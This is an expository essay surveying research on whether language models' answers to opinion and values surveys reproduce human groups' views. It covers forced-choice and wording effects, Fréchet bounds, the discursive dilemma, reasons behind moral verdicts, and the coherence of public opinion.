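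Base models also mostly agreed with the poll on which groups were far apart and which were close (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75), but they understated the differences, at about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models exaggerated the differences about twofold and were less accurate about which groups differed most. This fits the earlier example in which a prompt naming Russia made an assistant model answer far more conservatively than Russians do.

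Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training gives a model one dominant character, the helpful assistant, which then plays the respondent. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes a model's output less varied. Some of the gap may also come from the prompts, since the base models continued an interview while the post-trained models followed an instruction. All the questions were about economics. Only the large companies can run the test on the base versions of their strongest models.

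Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't necessarily make its answers more like people's. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, gave ten models an unpublished 2010 survey that had asked Korean shoppers which instant noodles they would buy, and how many, under various promotions. Prompts that asked for explicit reasoning made the distributions of the models' answers less like the shoppers'. Several models got the average number of packets roughly right, but even the best model was more than twice as far from the real distributions as a prediction that ignored the promotions and repeated the shoppers' overall distribution every time.

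### Forced answers

Researchers have often forced models to take a side. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, presents 62 statements with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. It then places the respondent on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

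Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out. Of the ten models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, four gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and the most compliant one answered about three quarters of them. Outright refusals were rare. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 and gave arguments for both sides in 63. The questionnaire has no option for such replies, though they may be better evidence of how a model handles a moral question than a forced "agree" is.

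When the researchers forced the models to choose, small changes in wording could reverse the answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 14. The answers changed again when the models could reply freely, as they can in ordinary use. Yet both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also defends the test, arguing that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. A forced questionnaire therefore seems a better guide to the general direction of a model's answers than to its position on any particular moral issue.

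The lack of a neutral option can also affect much more serious conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked the same model whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair among 11 countries. It again favoured some nationalities on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

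Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice largely produced the ranking. But post-training may have taught the model to call all lives equal, and the forced choice may have exposed a preference that this training hides. Comparing the two scales can't show which explanation is right.

### Changes of format and tone

In the rest of their study, Khan and colleagues examine three assumptions behind the claim that a model is close to some culture: that the result stays the same when only the format changes, that a match on some issues extends to others, and that a prompt can make a model answer as people in a given country do. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

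To test stability, researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the answer scale or asked models for the text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the scale may therefore change which country a model appears to resemble.

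A second test used a hiring task, in case models behave more consistently when nobody asks about their values. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions, and tested which letters the five models preferred. They varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, which role the prompt gave the model (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach), and whether the model had to give reasons first. Each change significantly altered the ratings on at least three of the six dimensions. Not all of these changes are trivial, though, since a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter.

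Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked whether noise of this kind is large enough to blur the positions of models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before each question came one of 30 short instructions, which described the respondent in ten ways ("an average human being", "a typical person" and so on) and in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one version ten times. For each model m and question q they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio,

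NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the prompt stays the same, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio of the noise in one model's answers to σ_culture was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question for which it could be calculated.

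Suppose a model's answers on the ten-point abortion scale vary by 0.5 on repetition and by 1.5 across instructions, while models typically differ by 1.6. Adding the two kinds of noise and dividing by the difference between models gives a ratio of 2.0/1.6 = 1.25. Adding them is a strict test, because independent errors partly cancel. The usual formula for combining them gives √(0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.58, which puts the ratio just below 1. The ratio also rises when models agree with one another, even if each one answers consistently. But commercial interfaces limited how far Nguyen and Ahmad could measure random variation, so the ratios for models accessed through those interfaces may be too low.

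Of the ten questions, the one on abortion had the highest median ratio, 1.38. The question on homosexuality had a lower ratio, 0.57, but mainly because four models always gave the maximum answer of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer than it did under the standard instruction in 25 of the 29 other versions. Llama 3.1 8B refused both questions under every instruction, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride, so neither can be placed on the map. Models are most likely to refuse or give inconsistent answers on the contested questions that would best distinguish one moral outlook from another, which is a problem for anyone studying morality.

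Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units, a distance comparable to that between countries on the map, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. Size alone did not determine how steady a model was. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. As with the Political Compass, the broad direction was more stable than the exact position. With the neutral instruction, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half of the map, which includes tolerance and political participation, rather than the half for concern with economic and physical security. They asked everything in English, so their results don't show whether Chinese or Arabic prompts would have moved the models developed for those languages.

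### Order and wording effects in people

Order and wording affect people's survey answers too, so sensitivity alone doesn't disqualify a model as a stand-in for people. A good stand-in might even need to be sensitive in the same ways. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether models are, using Pew questions, in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023). They made five kinds of change that shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden", and three that don't, such as adding typing errors or scrambling letters inside words.

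None of the nine models, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, reacted as people do to all five changes in wording, and misspellings changed every model's answers. Models trained on human feedback reacted less than base models to wording that affects people, and more to misspellings. Models that matched people's opinions more closely were not more likely to react to wording as people do. People are also less affected by wording when they are sure of their opinion, but the models with more uncertain answers were not the ones that shifted.

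Tjuatja and colleagues focused more on the direction of these effects than on their size. Williams and colleagues found that reversing the answer scale changed their models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.8 points on the ten-point abortion scale. They describe order effects in human surveys as generally modest, though the comparison is rough because the human findings come from other questions. The 0.20 change is also well above the 0.114 by which the 15 countries typically differed.

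People tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a human effect of around 10%. Models can lean the other way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a preference for "no" in English, found in a test with 37,975 question variations.

When pollsters randomise the order of answer options, the order effects largely cancel and people's opinions remain. Williams and colleagues reversed the scale for half of their samples, and *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for surveying models, can reverse or shuffle options. But these corrections cannot recover opinions that the answers never contained, as the base models' near-even answers to the census questions show.

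### Steering towards a country and extending a match

Khan and colleagues tested whether a prompt can make models answer as people in a given country do. They had the five models answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. They then used a program to optimise the prompt on half of the questions, with the real answers as examples, and the ratio fell to 1.94. Even then, some other country's answers would usually have been a better substitute than the model's.

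The improvement shows how much the prompt matters. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing single answers with national results, which combine many people's answers and so lie closer together. Daryani and colleagues had newer models write out percentages and placed countries much more accurately.

The other assumption, which Khan and colleagues call extrapolability, matters most for moral frameworks. Someone who finds that a model agrees with Japan on family and religion may conclude that it would also agree with Japan on punishment or duty. That conclusion holds only if a culture's position on some issues predicts its position on others. To test this, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer the Values Survey Module as a typical person from each of its countries. The module, a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert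 Hofstede, scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism, power distance (how far people accept inequalities of power) and uncertainty avoidance.

The paper then groups countries with similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller subset of them. If a few dimensions predicted the rest, a small subset would produce nearly the same groups as all six. The paper compares groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two groupings agree about whether a pair of countries belongs together. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

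Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched those from the full set little better than chance. The index rose above 0.8 only with many more dimensions, when the selection already contained much of the full set. Real survey results from the same countries showed much the same pattern. A country's position on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions is therefore a poor guide to its position on the others, whether the answers come from people or from a model.

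People and models differed in which dimensions contributed most to the grouping of countries. In the human data, indulgence (how freely people gratify their desires) contributed most to the full grouping, and masculinity disrupted it. In the models' answers, uncertainty avoidance contributed most, and long-term orientation was disruptive. The dimensions may therefore be related differently in the models' answers than in real countries, which comparing one dimension at a time would not reveal. But each country's answers came from only one of the five models, so some countries may have been grouped together because the same model answered for them.

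These results are also about countries, but individual people hold moral frameworks. Two dimensions can be unrelated across national averages even if people within every country who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

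## Why matching answers question by question leaves the framework open

Suppose a model had none of the problems with order, wording and tone, and its answer distribution matched a group's exactly on every question. Someone who had only these distributions would still not know which answers came from the same people, whether the majority positions are consistent with one another, or why anyone holds them.

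### What the marginals leave undecided

Imagine that 60% of a group want euthanasia to be legal and 50% want abortion to be legal. The share who want both can't be above 50%, because only half the group wants legal abortion. It can't be below 10% either, because 60% and 50% add up to 110%, so at least a tenth of the group must be in both camps. Any share in between is possible. In general, if a share a of the group holds one position and a share b holds another, the share who hold both lies between

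max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

Entropy, the measure of how evenly answers are spread, also puts a number on what the marginals leave out. Without normalisation it is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, in bits. For several questions, the same formula applies to the shares of all the combinations of answers. If a researcher simulates respondents by drawing each answer independently from the correct marginals, the information lost is

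I = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(X_n) − H(X₁, X₂, …, X_n),

where H(X₁) is the entropy of the answers to the first question and the last term is the entropy of the combinations. Take two evenly split issues on which everyone who says yes to one also says yes to the other. Each question has an entropy of 1 bit. Only two combinations occur, each with a share of one half, so the joint entropy is also 1 bit, and the loss is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Half of the independently simulated respondents would say yes to one issue and no to the other, which nobody in the group does.

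For the group divided 60 to 40 on euthanasia and 50 to 50 on abortion, the two extremes and the independent case look like this:

| Both legal | Euthanasia only | Abortion only | Neither | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 0.61 bits |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0.61 bits |

The two opinions go together in the top row and nearly exclude each other in the bottom row. A model with the right marginals gets a perfect question-by-question score in all three cases. The loss can grow with the number of questions. For ten evenly split questions that correlate perfectly, it is 10 − 1 = 9 bits. If each answer were simulated independently, only one in 512 simulated respondents would give a set of answers that some real member of the group gave.

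Real opinions are rarely so tightly connected. Pew Research Center's *Broad Public Support for Legal Abortion Persists 2 Years After Dobbs* (2024) reports the share of Americans who gave each answer to two statements, and the share who gave each combination of answers. The first statement was that the decision to have an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman, and 73% said it described their views at least somewhat well. The second was that human life begins at conception, so an embryo is a person with rights, and 54% said the same.

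| | Accept both | Woman's decision only | Embryo's rights only | Accept neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 32% | 41% | 21% | 4% |
| Independent answers | 39% | 34% | 15% | 12% |
| Smallest possible overlap | 27% | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Largest possible overlap | 54% | 19% | 0% | 27% |

The survey row leaves out the few people who did not answer. Drawing the two answers independently would triple the share who accept neither statement, but would lose only about 0.1 bits of information. Pew Research Center describes the 32% who accept both as "cross-pressured". Most of that overlap follows from the marginals alone, since given those marginals at least 27% had to accept both. The figures had hardly changed in January 2026, when a new Pew survey found that 72% of Americans accepted the first statement, 56% accepted the second and a third accepted both (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo 2026, *Majority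 of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*). With the new marginals, the share accepting both had to be between 28% and 56%.

The bounds are tighter when people mostly agree. If 95% of a group hold one position and 90% another, between 85% and 90% must hold both. If a group splits evenly on both questions, the share holding both can be anything from 0 to 50%. Marginals are therefore least informative about how answers combine on the questions that divide people most, which include many moral ones. In practice, Williams and colleagues found that neither of the two steering methods they tested reproduced the correlations between people's answers.

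### Majority positions that contradict each other

In both Pew surveys a majority accepted each statement, but only about a third of Americans accepted both. Anyone who pieced together a typical American from the majority answers would get a person with a minority view. At least that view is coherent, since someone can believe that an embryo has rights and still think that the woman alone should decide. Majority positions can also be logically inconsistent, even if nobody in the group contradicts themselves. Consider a population of three equal groups:

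| | This practice does serious harm | What does serious harm should be banned | This practice should be banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent. The second thinks the practice is harmful but doesn't believe that harm justifies a ban, while the third would ban harmful practices but doesn't think this one is harmful. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

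The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges find that there was a contract, two find a breach, and only one finds both, so the defendant is liable if the court votes on each premise but not if it votes directly on liability. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argue that the problem can arise in any group that judges connected questions, and call it the discursive dilemma. They describe three employees who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so every condition has a two-thirds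 majority, but all three employees reject the sacrifice.

A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always combine individuals' consistent judgments into a complete and consistent set for the group if it meets three conditions: it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, it counts everyone equally, and it decides each proposition in the same way, using only people's judgments on that proposition. Reading a group's view off a poll one question at a time is a procedure of this kind.

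This is a particular problem for models that put nearly all their probability on a group's most common answer, as text-davinci-003 did. A user of such a model would read that the practice does serious harm, that whatever does serious harm should be banned, and that the practice should not be banned. If a model instead exactly matched the share of people giving each answer to all three questions, but someone drew each simulated respondent's answers independently, the chance of getting this contradictory set would be 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%. It would be the most common set, at least twice as common as any other, though nobody in the population holds it.

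Marginals can sometimes prove that some people contradict themselves. If 70% accepted each premise and 70% rejected the ban, the three shares would add up to 210%, so at least 10% of the population would have to hold all three positions. But marginals like these cannot prove that people are consistent. If each share were two thirds, the share who contradict themselves could be zero, as in the table, or as high as two thirds.

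In some populations, the majority positions do fit together. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the paradox disappears if people can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three groups above can't be arranged this way. They could be if the third group rejected both premises and the ban, and the majority would then hold exactly the second group's positions. So when opinion runs along a single left–right scale, the majority answers describe views that one person could consistently hold, but the answers to each question taken alone don't show whether opinion runs along such a scale.

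### The same verdicts for different reasons

Even someone who knew the full joint distribution of survey answers might not know the reasons behind it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) calls an agreement incompletely theorised when people agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow justification for it, but not on any deeper principle. For example, people may agree on protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because an obscure species might one day yield a medicine. People who agree that the law should protect trade unions may likewise want this for the sake of democracy, industrial peace or basic rights.

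In an invented example, everyone in one population wants to protect species out of duty to nature. In a second population, a third of people share that reason, a third want to protect species for their role in their habitats, and a third for the medicines they might yield. When a poll asks about wolves, whales and a rare medicinal plant, everyone in both populations wants to protect all three, so the joint distributions of answers are identical. If the poll then asks about a beetle that has no effect on its habitat and can't yield a medicine, support is 100% in the first population and 33% in the second. A model that perfectly reproduced the earlier answers would have no basis for telling the two populations apart.

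Sunstein thinks such agreements are good for a legal system, because judges who disagree about fundamental questions still have to decide cases together. He also argues that people rarely accept both a general theory and all the steps that connect it to a particular conclusion. A person may know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, and a better survey would not uncover the missing reasons. People can also agree on a general principle but disagree about a particular case, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

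The beetle separated the two populations, but such a question may not always exist. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) show that two moral theories can give the same verdicts in every situation and still differ in their reasons. Suppose one traveller believes that taking off one's shoes indoors is morally important in Japan and unimportant in Spain, while another believes that what matters everywhere is respect for local custom. They will take off their shoes in the same houses. Dietrich and List compare this to rival scientific theories that fit all the same observations.

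Some philosophers, such as Jamie Dreier, think the difference matters little in such cases. That is reasonable for a pollster, whose results will be the same even if they mistake one traveller for the other, provided the two always give the same answers. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model has captured a group's moral framework, because a framework includes the justifications for its verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves.

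### When positions reveal a framework

Positions can sometimes still reveal the moral framework behind them. Dietrich and List describe a moral theory in terms of which properties of an option matter and which sets of properties outweigh which others. In the simplest theories, every property has a numerical weight, positive or negative, and the best option has the highest total. If groups count the same properties and differ only in the weights, we can learn a lot about their frameworks from a few answers.

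Suppose two groups judge health programmes only by how much suffering they relieve and how much they cost, both in arbitrary units. They rate each programme from −5 to 5 according to

rating = a × suffering relieved − b × cost,

but with different weights a and b.

| Programme | Suffering relieved | Cost | Group A's rating | Group B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
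| Screening | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| New clinic (predicted) | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Group A's first two ratings give 3a − b = 5 and 2a − 2b = 2, so a is 2 and b is 1. Group B's first two ratings give a = 1 and b = 2. These values also give the clinic's ratings without another survey. The rating is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 for group A and 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 for group B.

Here the researcher doesn't need to link each person's answers across questions. Even if the members of a group have different weights, the group's average rating depends only on the average weights, so averages from separate questions are enough to predict the average for a new one. This is the best case for learning a moral outlook from marginal distributions. Real answers contain noise, so the researcher would need more than two. The considerations also have to vary separately. If every programme in the survey cost one unit for every two units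 of suffering it relieved, group A's ratings would be the same as those of a group that gave suffering a weight of 1.5 and ignored cost.

The method fails when groups differ in kind, either because one counts something that another ignores or because one treats it as a veto that no benefit can outweigh. For example, group C might have the same weights as group A but reject any programme that destroys human embryos.

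| Programme | Suffering relieved | Cost | Destroys embryos | Group A's rating | Group C's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 3 | 1 | No | 5 | 5 |
| Screening | 2 | 2 | No | 2 | 2 |
| New clinic | 4 | 3 | No | 5 | 5 |
| Embryonic stem-cell treatment | 4 | 3 | Yes | 5 | −5 |

The groups' answers about the first three programmes are indistinguishable, and a hundred more questions about programmes without embryos would not separate them. A model trained on those answers could predict group C's responses to such questions perfectly and still place its answer about the stem-cell treatment at the opposite end of the scale.

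Asking about the treatment shows that group C differs from group A, but not that group C has a veto. It might instead subtract 10 for the destruction of embryos, since 2 × 4 − 3 − 10 is also −5. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need a case with a larger benefit. A treatment that relieved 8 units of suffering at a cost of 2 would score 2 × 8 − 2 − 10 = 4 if the group subtracts 10, and −5 if it has a veto. Approval would rule out a veto, but refusal would not prove one, because a still larger benefit might have changed the answer.

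Dietrich and List discuss a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin's work in which a rule that fits the first answers fails on the next. The three options are to cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Dietrich and List assign these a total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Many people may prefer the second option to the first and the third to the second, which fits the rule of maximising welfare. Under that rule, they would also prefer the third to the first. But it seems wrong to let someone die to spare any number of people a very slight impairment. Dietrich and List explain this by a further property, disrespect, which the third option has only when the alternative is saving the dying person. Neither of the first two comparisons involves disrespect, so the answers to them can't show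 whether a respondent cares about it.

Weights can also depend on context. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that an act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it as a protest against an unjust law. A model that had learned a fixed negative weight for illegality would wrongly count it against the protest.

### What richer questionnaires can add

One could reply that these objections apply only to thin surveys. Linking each person's answers across questions, asking about principles and reasons as well as verdicts, and deliberately varying the considerations would each help.

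The most direct way to make a model's combinations of answers realistic is to train it on answers linked by respondent. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) trained models on linked answers as well as on single questions, and their combinations came much closer to those of real respondents. But as questions are added, the number of possible combinations soon exceeds any sample. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so a survey of 60,000 people could observe fewer than 6% of them. Researchers can use such a survey to estimate the 190 correlations between pairs of questions, but to estimate the full distribution of combinations they need assumptions about how opinions fit together.

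Asking about principles would separate the three groups that disagreed about the ban, and asking for reasons would separate people who protect species for different reasons. The answers are still only partial evidence of what people will conclude. In the same month as its 2024 abortion survey, Pew reported that Americans overwhelmingly consider access to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) a good thing. Fertility clinics commonly discard embryos, yet 54% accepted that an embryo is a person with rights. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some people hold both views. They may see a difference between the cases, accept the principle only loosely, or never have connected the two. A model that applied the principle strictly would wrongly predict that these people oppose access to IVF.

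Varying the considerations works well if the researcher knows which ones matter and if their weights add up. With ten considerations that are each present or absent, ten well-chosen ratings are then enough in principle to find the weights. If the effect of each consideration may depend on all the others, there are 1,024 combinations to ask about. Most moral outlooks probably lie between these extremes, so a good questionnaire can narrow the possibilities a great deal without covering every combination.

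A survey can't vary a consideration that nobody has thought of. Someone writing a survey on medical ethics in 1950 would have had little reason to ask about embryos in a laboratory, since the first child conceived through IVF was born only in 1978. Groups A and C could have given the same answers to all the survey's questions about vaccines, hospitals and costs, however many there were.

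## How coherent people's own moral views are

Groups A and C rated health programmes by a fixed formula. Real people's opinions are much less orderly, and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how much less. The answer matters for simulating public opinion, because a model that answered every question from one set of principles might misrepresent most of the people it simulates.

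The argument began with Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). As an example of constraint, meaning how well one of a person's views predicts another, he noted that someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive income taxes.

Little of this predictability comes from logic. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower taxes and a better-balanced budget, but Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be the ones most insistent on cutting taxes. Converse thought that people mostly learn opinions in packages, which a very small number of people put together and present as natural wholes. The combinations can surprise an outsider. For example, the Shakers, an American religious sect, practised celibacy, dressed plainly and withdrew from the world, but they were also enthusiastic about labour-saving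 devices and built a forerunner of the washing machine.

People can learn which beliefs go together without learning why. Converse expected a large majority of Americans to know that communists were atheists, but would have been surprised if more than a quarter had even tried to explain the connection. People who do know why beliefs go together can work out how someone who holds them would respond to new questions.

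Even political elites may owe their consistency to social pressure. Coppock and Green (2022) found that their elite sample lacked what Converse called dynamic constraint, where a change in one opinion forces changes in related ones. Their experiment suggests that elites may be more likely to be criticized for inconsistent positions.

### Converse's evidence

In 1956 interviews, Americans described the parties and candidates in their own words. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9% mentioned one but used it little. The largest share, 42%, judged politicians by what they would do for groups such as farmers or workers, and 22.5% mentioned no policy at all. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, yet he felt strongly that private business should run housing and electric power. People who used the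 abstract scales had more education, knew more about politics and were more interested in it.

Perhaps the others had organised opinions that they couldn't put into words. To check, Converse compared how a national sample and candidates for Congress in 1958 answered specific policy questions. The table gives the average strength of the link between two answers, from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible).

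| | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' views on a domestic issue predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than ordinary citizens' views on one domestic issue predicted their views on another.

Converse also compared the answers the same people gave in several interviews about two years apart. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side both times. People's party loyalty was far more stable than their opinions on any policy.

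Converse was puzzled that people's answers in the first interview predicted those in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had gradually been changing their minds, the first answers should have been worse predictors. He concluded that, on at least some questions, one group held the same opinion throughout and nearly everyone else answered at random. If a share s of the public has a stable opinion and the others flip a coin, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is 13/20, s = 0.30. A third interview would not identify all the coin-flippers, because a quarter of them, or 17.5% of the public, would take the same side all three times, as would the 30% with stable opinions.

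Only the question about the role of government and private business in housing and electricity fitted this model almost perfectly. Converse had picked it as the most likely to fit. The other questions came fairly close.

### Unstable opinions or vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, offered an explanation of the same puzzle that is kinder to the public. He proposed that people have fairly steady opinions but that vague questions and answer categories make them hard to report. If each answer is a true opinion plus a new error, answers four years apart should agree as well as answers two years apart, as Converse had found. Achen estimated that vague questions accounted for nearly all the inconsistency and affected different kinds of people about equally. He also noted that Converse had reworded the questions for the candidates, which weakens the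 comparison in the table.

Errors also make opinions look less connected than they are. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two questions and people's true opinions don't change in between, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.4, a survey would find a correlation of only 0.2.

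When researchers average several questions on one subject, the errors in individual answers partly cancel out. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) did this in *The Strength of Issues* and concluded that most people hold stable opinions, at least within broad areas such as economic policy. The opinions of politically knowledgeable people were only moderately more stable than those of others.

But averaging removes all random variation, including real wavering. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that people may hold conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer with whichever comes to mind. Suppose 70% of someone's thoughts about assisted dying favour it. If each answer reflects one thought drawn at random, this person takes the same side twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is close to a coin flip even though the person has thought about the question and leans one way.

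In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2018), Freeder, Lenz and Turney analyzed a panel of 475 Americans who answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging each person's four answers raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. They then divided people by the number of these issues on which they could correctly place the presidential candidates relative to each other. The correlation was 0.88 among people who did so on all four issues and 0.36 among those who did so on none. Everyone answered the same questions, so vague wording alone can't explain the gap.

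From this and other panels, Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. People who knew the parties' positions tended to have more stable views, but mainly if they agreed with their own party. Some of them may have chosen a party for its positions, while others may have adopted their party's positions. Freeder and colleagues don't determine how common each was, so even a correlation of 0.88 doesn't show that people derive their opinions from principles.

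People may hold firmer opinions on moral questions than on economic ones. Converse and Gregory Markus, who studied the same 1970s panel, found that people's answers about abortion and marijuana changed less than their answers about foreign policy.

### Partisans who are not consistent

Since then, Americans' opinions have come to match their parties more closely without necessarily becoming more consistent with each other. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) found that in election surveys from 1972 to 2004, the correlation between people's opinions and their party rose substantially, but the correlation between their opinions on different issues hardly changed. They attribute this mostly to voters changing their party labels, which was easier once the parties had moved apart.

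The two trends are compatible because a modest link to party creates only a very small link between issues. If two opinions are related only through party, their correlation is the product of their correlations with party. If both of those rise from 0.2 to 0.3, the correlation between the opinions rises only from 0.04 to 0.09. But the data on these trends end in 2004. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski describes a later spike in issue alignment, so Americans may be more consistent today.

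A weak correlation across a whole country can also hide strong patterns that cancel out. Economic and moral conservatism might go together in half the population, with a correlation of 0.5, and oppose each other in the other half, with a correlation of −0.5. If the halves are otherwise alike, the correlation for the whole population is zero, even though opinions within each half are organised.

In *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics*, Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014) used American election surveys from 1984 to 2004 to group people by which opinions go together, so a consistent liberal and a consistent conservative fall in the same group. They found three groups. Ideologues are consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Alternatives combine conservative moral views with liberal economic ones, or the reverse. They are disproportionately rich and secular or poor and religious, like a working-class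 churchgoer who wants both redistribution and traditional morals. Agnostics' opinions are only weakly related to each other.

Converse considered whether people organise their opinions in their own ways, but rejected the idea because their answers changed so much over time. Baldassarri and Goldberg can't fully answer him, because their data cover different people in each survey year. But income and religiosity predict who is an alternative, which would be hard to explain if their combination of views were just noise.

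### Moral questionnaires across countries

The liberal–conservative scale is a limited guide to how moral views fit together outside American politics. Schwartz's more general theory arranges ten values in a circle and predicts that the closer together two values are on the circle, the more strongly people's ratings of them correlate. Researchers test this by mapping the values so that those with more strongly correlated ratings lie closer together. Schwartz's 1992 study covered 20 countries, and later work has brought the total to more than 80. The broad oppositions, such as self-direction against tradition, appear in most samples, though neighbouring values often overlap on the map.

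Some of the opposition comes from the scoring. Subtracting a person's average makes the ten scores add up to zero. Ten equally variable scores that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11, even if the original ratings were unrelated. The scoring doesn't explain why the values that Schwartz placed opposite each other have the most negative correlations.

To compare countries, researchers also need to know whether a questionnaire works the same way in each of them, a property called measurement invariance. In the usual model, a person's answer to an item is

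answer = a + b × strength of the value + error.

The least demanding requirement is that the same items belong to the same value everywhere. Metric invariance also requires b to be equal across countries, so that researchers can compare how values relate to one another. Scalar invariance requires a to be equal as well, and without it, comparisons of average scores can mislead. Suppose people in two countries value tradition equally, with an average strength of 3, and b is 0.8 in both. If a milder translation raises a from 1.0 to 1.5 in one country, its average answer rises from 3.4 to 3.9, and its people seem more traditional than they are.

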